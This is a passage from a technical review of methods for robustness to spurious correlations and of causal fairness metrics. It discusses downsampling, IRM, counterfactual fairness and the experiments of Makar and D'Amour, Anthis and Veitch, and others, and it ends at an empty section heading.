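Removing the association from the training data was the most reliable method. Downsampling raised the average from 57% to 65% on the first three datasets and from 38% to 62% on the others, although with these rates it keeps only 40% of the training examples. Upsampling, which repeats the rare cases, reached 64% and 56%. The other methods that did well, LISA and one that retrains the last layer on balanced data, also involve some balancing. Stopping ordinary training at the best moment did not help, even with access to the test data. The nineteenth algorithm, backdoor adjustment, appears only in a separate comparison with default settings, where it beat ordinary training on two of five datasets and did much worse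 on SHAC (52% against 83%).

A second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, suggests why balancing works. It measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. When the researchers pooled the sources, downsampling raised it from 0.69 to 0.76 on the first three datasets and from 0.51 to 0.71 on the others. When they calculated it separately for each source and took the average, downsampling made almost no difference (0.74 before and 0.73 after on the first three, and 0.69 both times on the others). So the models trained without downsampling ranked cases within a source about as well as those trained with it, but they added a large bonus or penalty for the source itself, as the ordinary predictor in the running example does.

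The benchmark is much weaker evidence against IRM, MMD and group DRO, because it uses versions that do not suit the problem. Its MMD penalty compares whole sources and ignores the label, although the paper's theory requires f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Its group DRO uses the two sources as groups, but a model that relies on the source is equally accurate on both during training, so there is no accuracy gap to correct. Its IRM treats each source as an environment. The label rates of the sources differ, so this version can reject the stable features, just as it would reject the sign in the running example if Z were the environment. The toolkit also includes CDANN, an adversarial method that does condition on the label, but it did no better than ordinary training (56% and 38%). With batches of 32 examples per source, only about six examples come from each rare combination, which may be too few for CDANN.

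*DeconDTN-Toolkit* also finds that the strength of the association predicts a model's accuracy well, with R² between 0.86 and 0.97 on the first three datasets. This follows almost by arithmetic, because a fixed model's accuracy for each combination of Y and Z stays the same and only the shares of the combinations change. Measuring those accuracies once and then monitoring the association in incoming data is still sound advice.

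### When balancing the data is enough

The benchmark's design favours downsampling. The researchers created the association by discarding cases according to Y and Z, and downsampling reverses that selection. Theory predicts that downsampling will succeed in the anti-causal, purely spurious case, where Makar and D'Amour show that the most accurate predictor for balanced data is also the best risk-invariant one.

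In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) work out when this result extends to other graphs. Balancing yields the best risk-invariant predictor if two conditions hold in the balanced data: X₀ is independent of Z given Y, and the rest of the input adds no information about Y once X₀ is known. They tested this on handwritten digits with a coloured patch of noise as the shortcut. Balancing raised accuracy on data without the association from 72% to 88%, and worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%. It failed when they added a second, unbalanced shortcut (56% worst-group accuracy) and when the colour depended on Y and Z together (0%). A conditional MMD penalty helped considerably in the last case but made results worse with the second shortcut.

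In the causal direction, balancing can create a dependence. In the earlier example, half of all reviews compare the product with a rival, regardless of sentiment. Suppose that half of the reviews are positive. After reweighting to make helpfulness independent of sentiment, comparisons appear in 43% of positive reviews and 56% of negative ones. A marginal penalty, which is right for the original data, would now discourage the model from using comparisons. Schrouff and colleagues observed this on Amazon reviews, where the penalty gave lower and less stable accuracy on balanced data than on the original data. A developer with a confounded causal task should use the penalty without balancing first.

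### A graph that does not fit its theory

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* assumes the graph X ← Z → Y, in which the source causes the label. It argues that a counterfactually invariant predictor has constant risk under provenance shift. For the causal direction, it also requires that Y(z) = Y(z') for all z and z', meaning that changing the source would never change the label. This requirement contradicts the arrow from Z to Y. If it holds, Z has no effect on Y, so their association must come from a common cause or from selection. The paper excludes hidden common causes of Y and Z from its scope, which leaves selection.

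A different problem arises in the anti-causal case if a hospital causes some of its patients' pneumonia, through infections caught on the ward. Sending a patient elsewhere could prevent the disease and remove the shadow from the X-ray. The shadow would no longer belong to X₀, so a counterfactually invariant predictor could not use it. With no confounding, the adjustment-set rule would give the condition f(X) ⊥ Z instead of the f(X) ⊥ Z | Y that the paper derives.

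Neither problem undermines the experiments. Subsampling by Y and Z is selection. Under selection, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is the right condition in the anti-causal direction, and also in the causal direction if the association is purely spurious. The proof by Makar and D'Amour also holds when there is an arrow from Z to Y, because it requires only that P(Y) and the process that produces X from Y and Z stay fixed. A predictor that relies on the shadow would still have constant risk, although it would not be counterfactually invariant. The benchmark therefore tests robustness to a changed association, but it cannot show that a model would give the same patient the same answer at another hospital.

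### IRM with suitable environments

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, published in November 2026, tests IRM with the variation it needs, using two training environments in which a shortcut agrees with the label at different rates, such as 70% and 90%. In the test set, the shortcut always points to the wrong label. The researchers created the shortcut in three ways (from the label itself, from a confounder and by selection) on each of three datasets. IRM beat ordinary training on the test set in all nine combinations, by 7 to 58 percentage points, but scored 2 to 12 points lower than ordinary training on data like the training set. One of the three tasks was anti-causal, with class proportions held constant.

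Accuracy also improved with a natural shortcut, the link between gender and profession in short biographies. Gender matched the stereotype for a profession in 99% of the biographies in one environment, 80% in the other and none in the test. Average accuracy across ten pairs of professions rose from 43% to 79%, but accuracy for attorneys and paralegals rose from 8% to only 47%.

These results do not contradict the DeconDTN benchmark, because the environments differ in exactly the way IRM requires. They also come from a single trainable layer on top of a frozen language model, which is less prone to the failures that theorists have found in more flexible models. The comparison omits downsampling, so it gives no reason to prefer IRM when Z is recorded.

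The strength of the penalty still matters. In another test, the researchers inserted actors' names into film reviews as a clue to the sentiment. When the name contradicted the label, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% with ordinary training, but only from 72% to 67% with IRM and a strong penalty. But on the whole test set, IRM with the strong penalty was 70% accurate, compared with 74% for ordinary training and 75% for IRM with a weaker penalty. The best penalty strength depends on how often misleading names will occur in use, which cannot be determined from the training data.

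## Choose the fairness metric that fits the causal graph

When base rates differ between groups, demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration by group generally conflict. The metrics themselves give no reason to prefer one, but the causal graph can. Veitch and colleagues point out that if Z is a protected attribute, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity under some graphs and equalized odds under others. They suggest treating counterfactual fairness as the basic requirement and using the graph to choose the metric, but they leave open whether this is ethically sound.

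Anthis and Veitch add calibration to this scheme. They also claim that the right metric is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, not just implied by it.

### Three sources of bias

As before, X₀ is the part of the input that Z does not affect. According to the main theorem of Anthis and Veitch, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to:

- demographic parity, if and only if no path between X₀ and Z carries association
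- equalized odds, if and only if no path between X₀ and Z carries association once we condition on Y
- calibration by group, if and only if no path between Y and Z carries association once we condition on X₀

The theorem assumes that the association between Y and Z is purely spurious and that Z shares no hidden cause with X or Y. Anthis and Veitch apply it to three common kinds of bias:

- Measurement error: X₀ → true outcome → Y ← Z
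- Selection on the label: X₀ → Y → entry into the data ← Z
- Selection on predictors: Y ← X₀ → entry into the data ← Z

A tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime can suffer from measurement error, because its data record only crimes that someone reported and prosecuted. Race (Z) affects whether a crime enters the record, for instance through police bias, but not whether the person commits it. The recorded label Y is then a collider on the path between X₀ and Z, so the two are independent unless we condition on Y. The right metric is therefore demographic parity, which does not condition on Y.

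Suppose 40% of each group commit a crime, and the police record every crime in the group with Z = 1 but only half of those in the group with Z = 0. A perfect predictor of crime flags 40% of each group, but among people with no recorded crime, it flags nobody with Z = 1 and 25% of those with Z = 0. An auditor who tested equalized odds against the records would conclude that the predictor is unfair to the group with Z = 0, which the police treat more leniently.

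Anthis and Veitch illustrate selection on the label with a hypothetical hospital that uses lab results to decide who gets a drug. People with the disease and people of higher socioeconomic status are both more likely to have had lab work. Because the data include only people who have had lab work, the path through selection into the data carries association. This path runs through the label Y, so conditioning on Y closes it, which gives equalized odds.

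Selection on predictors could arise when a bank predicts loan repayment using data only on its own customers, who chose the bank partly because of their finances and partly because of their group. The path through selection into the data is also open here, but it reaches Y only through X₀. Among customers with the same finances, group doesn't help predict repayment, so the metric that fits is calibration by group.

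Combined with the graphs of Veitch and colleagues, these cases give the following choices:

| Source of the association between Y and Z | Direction | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Z affects how the true outcome is recorded | either | demographic parity |
| Hidden common cause | X causes Y | demographic parity |
| Hidden common cause | Y causes X | equalized odds |
| Selection on Y and Z | either, if purely spurious | equalized odds |
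| Selection on X₀ and Z | X causes Y | calibration by group |

Anthis and Veitch also cover seven narrower metrics. For example, an analyst who is concerned only about missed cases can compare groups among people with Y = 1. An analyst who considers certain factors legitimate can require demographic parity among people who share those factors, such as Berkeley applicants to the same department.

The table applies to the dispute over COMPAS, in which critics compared error rates across races and defenders compared calibration. Both sides measured the tool against recorded re-arrests. If race affects who gets arrested but not who offends, demographic parity tests counterfactual fairness and neither of those comparisons does. That conclusion depends on the graph being correct, and real court data probably combine several biases. If entry into the data also depends on the recorded label and race,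 selection opens the path through the collider, and counterfactual fairness no longer implies any of the three metrics. It would instead imply f(X) ⊥ Z given true offending, which nobody records.

### The running example

In the running example, the predictor that uses only the sign is counterfactually invariant, and the graph gives equalized odds. The other two metrics would reject this predictor:

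| Metric | Quantity | Z = 1 | Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | share of patients flagged | 74% | 26% |
| Equalized odds | share of sick patients flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | share of healthy patients flagged | 20% | 20% |
| Calibration by group | share of flagged patients who are sick | 97% | 31% |

The ordinary predictor, which uses the marker, is calibrated by group. It gives a 97% or 69% chance of disease only to patients with Z = 1 and a 31% or 3% chance only to the others, and each figure is correct for its group. An analyst who insisted on calibration here would therefore reject the predictor based on the sign and keep the one that uses the shortcut.

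A positive prediction is right 97% of the time in one group and 31% in the other. How much this gap matters depends on why disease and group are associated in the data. If the association comes from how cases were selected, the gap is an artefact of the data. In a population where disease and group are unrelated and half the patients are sick, a positive prediction is right 80% of the time in both groups, and the sign rule meets all three metrics. If the disease really is more common in one group, the gap will persist in use, and a doctor needs to know about it.

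*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) similarly argues that equal model performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data represent the population accurately but reflect real disparities. Under selection bias, both performance comparisons and conditional independence tests can be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked.

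### Calibration, IRM and ordinary training

IRM requires Y ⊥ E | φ(X), so it becomes a method for calibration by group when the environments E are protected groups. Arjovsky and colleagues suggested using groups as environments but didn't name a fairness metric. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) makes the link to calibration and matches other training methods to fairness criteria, such as adversarial training conditioned on the label to equalized odds. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) also treats IRM's constraint as a fairness criterion.

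Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, make the connection between calibration and IRM precise for yes-or-no labels. If a score has the same relation to the label in every environment, some transformation of it is calibrated in all of them and has no higher squared error. Conversely, a score that is calibrated in every environment meets IRM's condition. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 90% chance of illness, but 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at another. The mismatch suggests that the model uses a feature whose relation to illness differs between the hospitals.

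Wald and colleagues prove that calibration removes all spurious features from a linear classifier under certain conditions, including normally distributed features. The theorem requires more than twice as many environments as spurious dimensions. The usual fairness problem has only two protected groups, which is too few even for one spurious feature, so the guarantee does not apply.

Ordinary training can also produce calibration by group without aiming for it. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018), ordinary logistic regression produced scores that were approximately calibrated by gender and by race. Leaving the group attribute out of the inputs made the calibration only slightly worse. Theory predicts this because the score with the lowest loss is the probability of Y given the inputs, and knowing Z adds little if Z can largely be inferred from those inputs.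 A calibrated score is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores race. COMPAS's defenders could show good calibration whether or not the tool relied on proxies for race.

Creager and colleagues report a fairness benefit from invariant learning, using environments inferred from an ordinary model's errors rather than demographic groups. They resampled US census records so that 94% of men and 6% of women had high incomes in the training data, and reversed these rates in the test data. An ordinary model was right 31% of the time on the test data. Their method reached 79%, compared with 61% for a method that gives more weight to examples a model gets wrong. They chose each method's settings by test accuracy, so the figures are optimistic. Inferred environments can supply the variation that IRM needs, but using sex as the environment would not.

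### The Adult income experiment

Anthis and Veitch tested their three cases on the Adult dataset, a set of 1994 US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They randomly assigned half the people to a simulated protected class, Z = 1. To give Z an effect on the input, they changed the recorded race of people in this class to "Other" with probability 0.8. They used the result as the unbiased target data.

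They then made three biased versions by applying one kind of bias to people with Z = 1. The probability was 0.8 for measurement error, 0.5 for selection on the label and 0.8 for selection on predictors. On each version they trained a naive predictor that uses X and Z, and an "unaware" predictor that uses only X. They built a counterfactually fair predictor by averaging the naive one over both values of Z:

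f_CF(X) = P(Z = 1) × f_naive(X, 1) + P(Z = 0) × f_naive(X, 0)

If the association is purely spurious, the naive predictor depends only on X₀ and Z. Averaging it over Z with fixed weights gives a predictor that depends only on X₀. This method needs data in which the same input occurs with both values of Z. In the running example the marker always equals Z, so the data contain no images that have the marker but Z = 0.

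The first table gives the accuracy of each predictor:

| Bias | Biased data: naive | Unaware | Fair | Target data: naive | Unaware | Fair | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 79.6% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on the label | 87.7% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6% | 65.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

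The 65.6% is probably a misprint for 86.56%, since the same predictor reached 87.0% on the target data. Under measurement error or selection on the label, the naive predictor is the best on the biased data and the worst on the target data. Under selection on predictors, the predictors hardly differ on the target data, because Z adds no information about income once X₀ is known, so ordinary training already finds the invariant predictor.

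The second table gives the gap between the two groups for the fair predictor, in percentage points:

| Bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.05 | 9.1 | −81.6 |
| Selection on the label | 13.2 | −0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each row, the metric that fits the graph has a gap of at most 0.4 points, and every other gap is at least 7.9 points. This clearly confirms that a counterfactually fair predictor meets the right metric when the graph is correct. But Anthis and Veitch created the biases themselves, so the experiment does not test whether an analyst could identify the graph of a real dataset. They also measured the metrics only for a predictor that was already fair. To support the word "equivalent", they would have had to train a model to meet the metric and check whether changing Z altered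 its predictions.

### Where the equivalence fails

If X₀ is independent of Z, any prediction computed from X₀ is too, so it satisfies demographic parity. Likewise, if X₀ is independent of Z given Y, the prediction satisfies equalized odds. The converse, that a predictor satisfying the relevant metric is unaffected by Z, depends on assuming faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that cancel exactly.

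Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption about nature, but less so about a trained model. Mechanisms that arose independently would have to match perfectly to cancel, whereas a developer who penalizes violations of a metric is searching for cancellations. Anthis and Veitch note that a predictor can achieve demographic parity by classifying some members of a group arbitrarily. Suppose a tool flags 40% of the defendants in one group based on their records and 40% of the other group at random. It satisfies demographic parity, but changing a defendant's group would change the prediction in 48% of cases (2 × 0.4 × 0.6).

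Training for accuracy discourages such an extreme rule because random flags waste information. Penalties can also work well in practice, as they did in the stress tests of Veitch and colleagues. But *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) found that methods for improving group fairness barely improved counterfactual fairness on two datasets of face photographs, CelebA and LFW. The paper concludes that faithfulness does not hold there. That explanation is plausible, but a group metric that doesn't fit the graph would also fail to produce counterfactual fairness.

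Faithfulness can also exclude fair predictors, as in Kusner and colleagues' car insurance example, where the fair predictor relies on an exact cancellation.

Calibration has a further problem, because even a counterfactually fair predictor can violate it. Anthis and Veitch's proof replaces f(X) with X₀. This is harmless when we ask whether the prediction is independent of Z, but calibration conditions on the prediction, which usually contains less information than X₀.

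Suppose a bank's customers have good, fair or poor credit records, and repay their loans 90%, 60% and 20% of the time respectively, whatever their group. Because of selection on predictors, the records of the two groups in the data differ:

| Group | Good | Fair | Poor | Repay overall | Repay if good or fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 65% | 80% |
| Z = 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 57.5% | 70% |

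A score equal to the repayment rate for each type of record is counterfactually fair and calibrated by group. If the bank approves everyone with a score above 50%, the decision is still counterfactually fair, but 80% of approved customers repay in one group and 70% in the other. Approving everyone is also counterfactually fair, and the repayment rates are then 65% and 57.5%. Assuming faithfulness does not make the claim about thresholds true, because conditioning on the decision leaves open a path from Z to Y through the remaining detail in the credit record, and under faithfulness an open path implies association.

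The theorem holds for a score that equals the probability of Y given X₀, so an auditor should test calibration on the score before thresholding. Anthis and Veitch's definition uses yes-or-no predictions, for which the theorem does not generally hold. Their 0.4-point gap shows that the resulting error can be small, but it may be larger in other cases.

A calibrated score can also be blatantly unfair. Suppose the bank infers each customer's group from other details in the application. It gives everyone with Z = 1 a score of 57.5% and scores everyone else by their records. Only one group receives each score, and the score is correct for that group, so Y is independent of Z given the score. Yet the bank ignores the credit history of everyone with Z = 1, and changing a customer's group would always change the score.

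### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter claim a much broader equivalence, between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity, without reference to a particular graph. They argue for each direction separately.

To show that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, they assume that the background variables U are independent of Z. They defend this on moral grounds, because U stands for what individuals control and a person's merit should not depend on race or sex. A counterfactually fair prediction has the same distribution for each person whatever Z is. Since U has the same distribution in every group, averaging over U gives every group the same distribution of predictions.

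This argument is correct under its assumption. Kusner and colleagues had already described conditions under which a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proves that it does for admissions without confounding. But Silva points out that this isn't true for other graphs. For example, a predictor that uses the race of a person's mother can be counterfactually fair, but its predictions will generally differ between racial groups.

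The reverse direction is the main point of contention. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor f that satisfies demographic parity and define

U = f(X, Z)

They then define a new predictor that returns U. Demographic parity makes U independent of Z, which they require of a background variable. Because the new predictor depends only on U, changing Z while holding U fixed never changes its output, so they conclude that it is counterfactually fair.

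When applied to the tool that flags one group at random, this construction treats the flag as a fixed trait of the defendant. The resulting causal model implies that a defendant from the randomly flagged group would have received the same flag in the other group, but the tool would actually have used that defendant's record. Silva calls this mistake reification, because it treats a mathematical construct as a real cause.

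Rosenblatt and Witter anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge Nilforoshan and colleagues' result that a predictor with demographic parity need not be counterfactually fair under a given causal model, but reply that they start with only a predictor and can choose the model. That makes their theorem true but nearly uninformative, because anyone who can choose the causal model after seeing the predictions can declare almost any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair.

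Silva also explains why the two notions sometimes do coincide. Suppose Z shifts a test score:

X = Z + ε

A linear predictor independent of Z must be f = X − Z = ε, or a multiple of it. The direct effect of Z cancels its effect through X, and because ε is the same whatever Z is, the predictor is counterfactually fair. Suppose instead that X = Z + ε_Z, where the same person would have a different noise term for each value of Z. The two models can produce identical data, and no experiment can distinguish them, but in the second model f = ε_Z, which changes with Z. Demographic parity leads to counterfactual fairness here only because the first model assumes a single noise term.

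Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods on law school data, with four groups defined by race and sex. Their two simple methods rank people within each group and give people with the same rank the same prediction. One does this exactly, and the other assumes a normal distribution. The comparison included two causal methods from Kusner and colleagues. The p-values below come from a test for differences between groups, so a small value is evidence against demographic parity.

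| Method | Root-mean-square error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.881 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| Subtract the estimated effects of race and sex | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Rank within groups, normal distribution | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Rank within groups, any distribution | 0.921 | 0.998 |
| Infer a hidden "knowledge" variable | 0.936 | 0.95 |

The ranking methods met demographic parity with less error than the hidden-variable method. They also keep the order of individuals within each group, while the causal methods changed that order considerably. Rosenblatt and Witter consider keeping the order important for trust. The subtraction method was supposed to be counterfactually fair, but it failed demographic parity. Silva attributes such failures to a misspecified causal model, not to the definition of counterfactual fairness.

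These results are a good argument for using the ranking methods to achieve demographic parity, but they are not evidence that the predictions are counterfactually fair. That would require each person to keep the same rank in the other group. Silva is right about the theorem, and an analyst who uses ranking to achieve counterfactual fairness should state and defend the assumption that ranks stay the same.

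### Demographic parity given a latent variable

A result from May 2026 replaces overall demographic parity with a stricter condition. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, consider students with an ability U that is independent of their sex Z. Ability and sex both affect coursework X, which affects the final grade. They prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to

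f(X, Z) ⊥ Z | U

Among students of equal ability, predictions must have the same distribution in every group. This resembles the adjustment-set rule, with ability as the adjustment set.

The proof requires that X and Z together determine U exactly. It also uses a weaker definition of counterfactual fairness than f(X(z)) = f(X(z')). To compute a student's counterfactual, Generali Lince and colleagues hold ability fixed but redraw chance influences, such as a distracting neighbour during homework. They then compare distributions of predictions rather than the two predictions for one student. The speck predictor would pass this test because the speck is a chance influence and half of the patients are predicted to be "diseased" whatever Z is. The result is therefore an equivalence with fairness for people of equal ability, and it does not settle Silva's objection about individuals.

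The new condition leads to a practical correction for an existing model. Let F_{u,z} be the share of students with ability u in group z whose predicted grade is at or below a given value, and let w_z be the size of each group as a share of the total. The most accurate fair predictor is

f_fair(x, z) = Σ_z' w_z' × F⁻¹_{u,z'}(F_{u,z}(f(x, z)))

where f is the most accurate unconstrained predictor. The formula finds a student's rank among students of the same ability and group, looks up the grade at that rank in every group, and averages these grades. In practice, the method sorts students into bands of similar ability. Its unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data.

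A synthetic test shows how overall parity can go wrong. X rises with ability in one group and falls with ability in the other:

X = U + noise if Z = 1, and X = −U + noise if Z = 0

A method that enforces overall demographic parity matches the highest values of X in the two groups, and so treats the most able students in one group like the least able in the other. This method closed the gap between the groups but left 25% of the original model's unfairness among people of equal ability. The new method reduced both the gap and this unfairness to zero, but its error was 101 times that of the nearly perfect original model, compared with 85 times for the demographic parity method.

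The difference was smaller on law school data, with ability estimated from a causal model. Overall parity removed 91% of the unfairness at equal ability and the new method removed 99%, and their errors were almost the same. So Rosenblatt and Witter's simple approach can come close to meeting the stricter condition when a higher score means roughly the same thing in both groups.

The result changed when a neural network estimated ability instead. Enforcing overall parity then increased the measured unfairness at equal ability to 16.6 times the original model's level. The new method reduced it to 20% of that model's level but left 77% of the overall gap between Black and white students. If estimated ability were independent of race, as the theorem assumes, equal treatment at each level of ability would also close the overall gap, so the network's estimate probably still contained information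 about race.

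## Judge whether fairness costs accuracy

Whether fairness lowers accuracy depends on the distribution in which we measure accuracy. In the running example, the predictor that uses only the sign satisfies equalized odds and is correct for 80% of patients. Following the marker is correct for 90% of patients in the training data, so the fair predictor is 10 percentage points less accurate there. At a hospital where disease and patient group are unrelated, the marker rule is correct for only half of patients, and the fair predictor is 30 points more accurate.

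Enforcing fairness usually lowers accuracy on the training distribution. No predictor has a lower expected loss there than the probability of Y given all of X. Makar and D'Amour point out that this predictor generally violates equalized odds in the anti-causal graph, so a model that satisfies equalized odds must do worse than the optimum. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove limits on what fair representation learning can achieve when the test data come from the training distribution. They attribute apparent contradictions in the literature to differences in how the datasets are biased.

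### When the fair predictor is the most accurate

Anthis and Veitch consider a developer who trains on data with selection bias, P, but wants accurate predictions in a target population without it, Q. Let f* be the counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest risk on P. Their theorem states that f* also has the lowest risk on Q of all predictors, fair or unfair, if the association between Y and Z in P comes from either of these sources:

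- selection on the label, with P(Y) = Q(Y)
- selection on predictors

The loss must reward accurate probabilities, as squared error and log loss do. The association must also be purely spurious, and Z must not share a hidden cause with X or Y.

The proof first shows that the best predictor on Q is fair. Without selection, nothing connects Z to Y, so the best prediction is the average of Y given X₀, the part of the input that Z does not affect. The proof then shows that this average is the same in P. If selection depends on X₀ and Z, it does not change how Y depends on X₀. If selection depends on Y and Z, the Bayes' rule argument from Veitch and colleagues applies again, as long as P and Q have the same label rate.

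The label rate affects which rule is more accurate. If only 10% of patients in the target population were sick, a patient with the sign in the running example would have a 31% chance of disease instead of 80%. Calling everyone healthy would then be right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the sign rule.

The theorem does not cover measurement error, because the training data then lack the true labels. In the earlier example, the police record every crime in one group but only half of those in the other. If the groups are equally large, the best fair predictor of the records gives someone who is certain to offend only a 75% chance. But in the Adult experiment, the fair predictor still did better on the target data than the one that used Z.

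The result also depends on Y and Z not being associated in the target. If a disease really is more common in one group, a predictor that uses the group can be more accurate at every hospital where this is true. Anthis and Veitch acknowledge that the outcome then depends on whether the fair predictor already captures all the information in Z about Y. Their theorem is a good answer to the claim that fairness always reduces accuracy, but a developer still has to show that the association in the data is an artefact.

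### The best risk-invariant predictor

Makar and D'Amour do not need to choose one target. They compare predictors across their whole family of distributions, in which only P(Z | Y) varies. They prove that the best risk-invariant predictor is

f*(X) = E[Y | X₀]

and that it satisfies equalized odds. Here we can recover X₀ from the image, and X₀ contains all the features through which disease affects the image.

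No risk-invariant predictor has a lower risk than f*. In the distribution in the family where Y and Z are unrelated, the rest of the image adds nothing about Y beyond X₀, so no predictor has a lower risk than f* there. Each risk-invariant predictor, including f*, has a constant risk across the family, so one that beat f* in any distribution would also beat it in this one, which is impossible. f* satisfies equalized odds because it uses only X₀, which is independent of Z given Y in the graph.

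A developer who wants the best stable performance in this setting therefore gives up nothing by requiring equalized odds. Demographic parity is different. The average prediction in a group is

E[f*(X) | Z = z] = Σ_y E[f*(X) | Y = y] × P(Y = y | Z = z)

In the running example, f* predicts an average disease probability of 68% for sick people and 32% for healthy people. Since 90% of one group and 10% of the other are sick, the average predictions for the two groups are 64% and 36%. These averages would be equal only if Y and Z were unrelated or the sign were useless. Otherwise, enforcing demographic parity rules out the best risk-invariant predictor.

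These results require the disease to look much the same in both groups. Makar and D'Amour consider this plausible for pneumonia in men and women, but not for heart conditions in children and adults, whose electrocardiograms look very different. The relation between fairness and robustness also changes in the causal direction, where demographic parity can be compatible with the best invariant predictor.

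### The chest X-ray experiment

Makar and D'Amour tested these predictions on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They kept images with a confident label of either pneumonia or no finding, which left 21,232 studies, and held out 30% for testing. They then sampled the training data so that 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women, and 90% of those without it were men.

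They made six test sets with the same pneumonia rate but different associations between sex and pneumonia. Women made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the sick patients, and men made up the same share of the healthy ones. On each set they compared the AUC of four versions of a standard image network: one without a fairness penalty, and one each with a marginal, conditional and reweighted MMD penalty.

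The network without a fairness penalty did best when the association matched the training data, but its AUC fell the most as the association weakened and then reversed. The marginal penalty, which enforces demographic parity, made the network count female sex as evidence against pneumonia, just as the equal-shares rule counts the marker as evidence against disease.

The conditional penalty should have removed the dependence on sex, but some remained. Each batch contained only about two sick men, so the penalty's value on the training data predicted its value on new data less reliably. The model trained with the reweighted penalty had a lower AUC than the model trained with the conditional penalty on data like the training set, but a higher AUC on the test sets that differed most from it.

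Makar and D'Amour also measured robustness as the difference between a model's highest and lowest log loss across the six test sets. Models with a smaller difference came closer to equalized odds, but not necessarily to demographic parity. The marginal penalty came closer to demographic parity than the reweighted penalty but gave a less robust model.

This is good evidence for the theory within the family of distributions it covers. The test images came from the same collection as the training images and the pneumonia rate never changed, so the result isn't evidence of how a model would perform at a new hospital.

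### An early test on toxic comments

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with IRM, described in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*. They trained classifiers to detect toxic comments on news articles, with Z indicating whether a comment was about a particular group of people. Half of the comments in each environment were toxic, and half were about the group. Z matched the toxicity label in 80% of comments in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The table gives accuracy for each choice of group.

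| Comments about | Ordinary, training association | IRM, training association | Ordinary, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse people | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on data like the training set and raised it by 5 to 10 points on the reversed data for three of the four groups. It also reduced the violation of equalized odds, from 50 to 30 points for comments about Black people and from 49 to 33 for comments about Muslims. So fairness and accuracy improved together when the association reversed.

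The gains were small compared with the 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimated for a classifier that ignored the association entirely. They also found that IRM had used comment length as a stable feature. Length is less objectionable than the group a comment is about, but it does not make a comment toxic. With only two training environments, IRM could not distinguish a cause from a feature that happened to be stable.

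### The case against causal fairness rules

Nilforoshan and colleagues reach a much less favourable conclusion. They study decisions instead of predictions, and use the example of a college with a limited number of places. The college values an applicant with features x at

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group, otherwise 0)

where λ ≥ 0 expresses how much it values diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if everyone with preferences of this form, whatever their λ, would prefer the same alternative. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, this was true of the best policy under every causal fairness rule they examined, including counterfactual fairness. For each one, another policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

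They prove that the problem arises generally for most of these rules. An efficient policy sets a cut-off for each group and admits everyone above it. One rule requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate, and also among those who would not. With a fixed number of places, equalizing the rates among those who would graduate determines both cut-offs. In almost every distribution, these cut-offs produce unequal rates among those who would not graduate. The same argument applies to ordinary equalized odds.

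Counterfactual fairness forces the college in the simulation to hold a lottery, in which every applicant has the same chance of admission whatever their score. Suppose that scores are either high or low, and that high scorers in group A have the best chance of admission, 60%. Had they belonged to group B, 70% of them would have scored high and 30% low. Fairness requires their average chance in that case to be 60% as well. Since nobody's chance exceeds 60%, high and low scorers in B must both have a 60% chance. Low scorers in A must match the average for their counterparts in B, so they have a 60% chance too.

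The proof requires that a person's score could have taken any value had they belonged to the other group. If changing race shifted every score by the same amount, the college could still select fairly by score, using cut-offs that differ by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a uniform shift unlikely. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could select fairly by age but still not by score.

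The claim that these rules leave everyone worse off is about decision makers with such preferences, not applicants. A weak applicant who wins a place in the lottery is better off than under a cut-off. But the result is a serious objection for a college that adopts counterfactual fairness to help a disadvantaged group.

### The assumptions that divide the two sides

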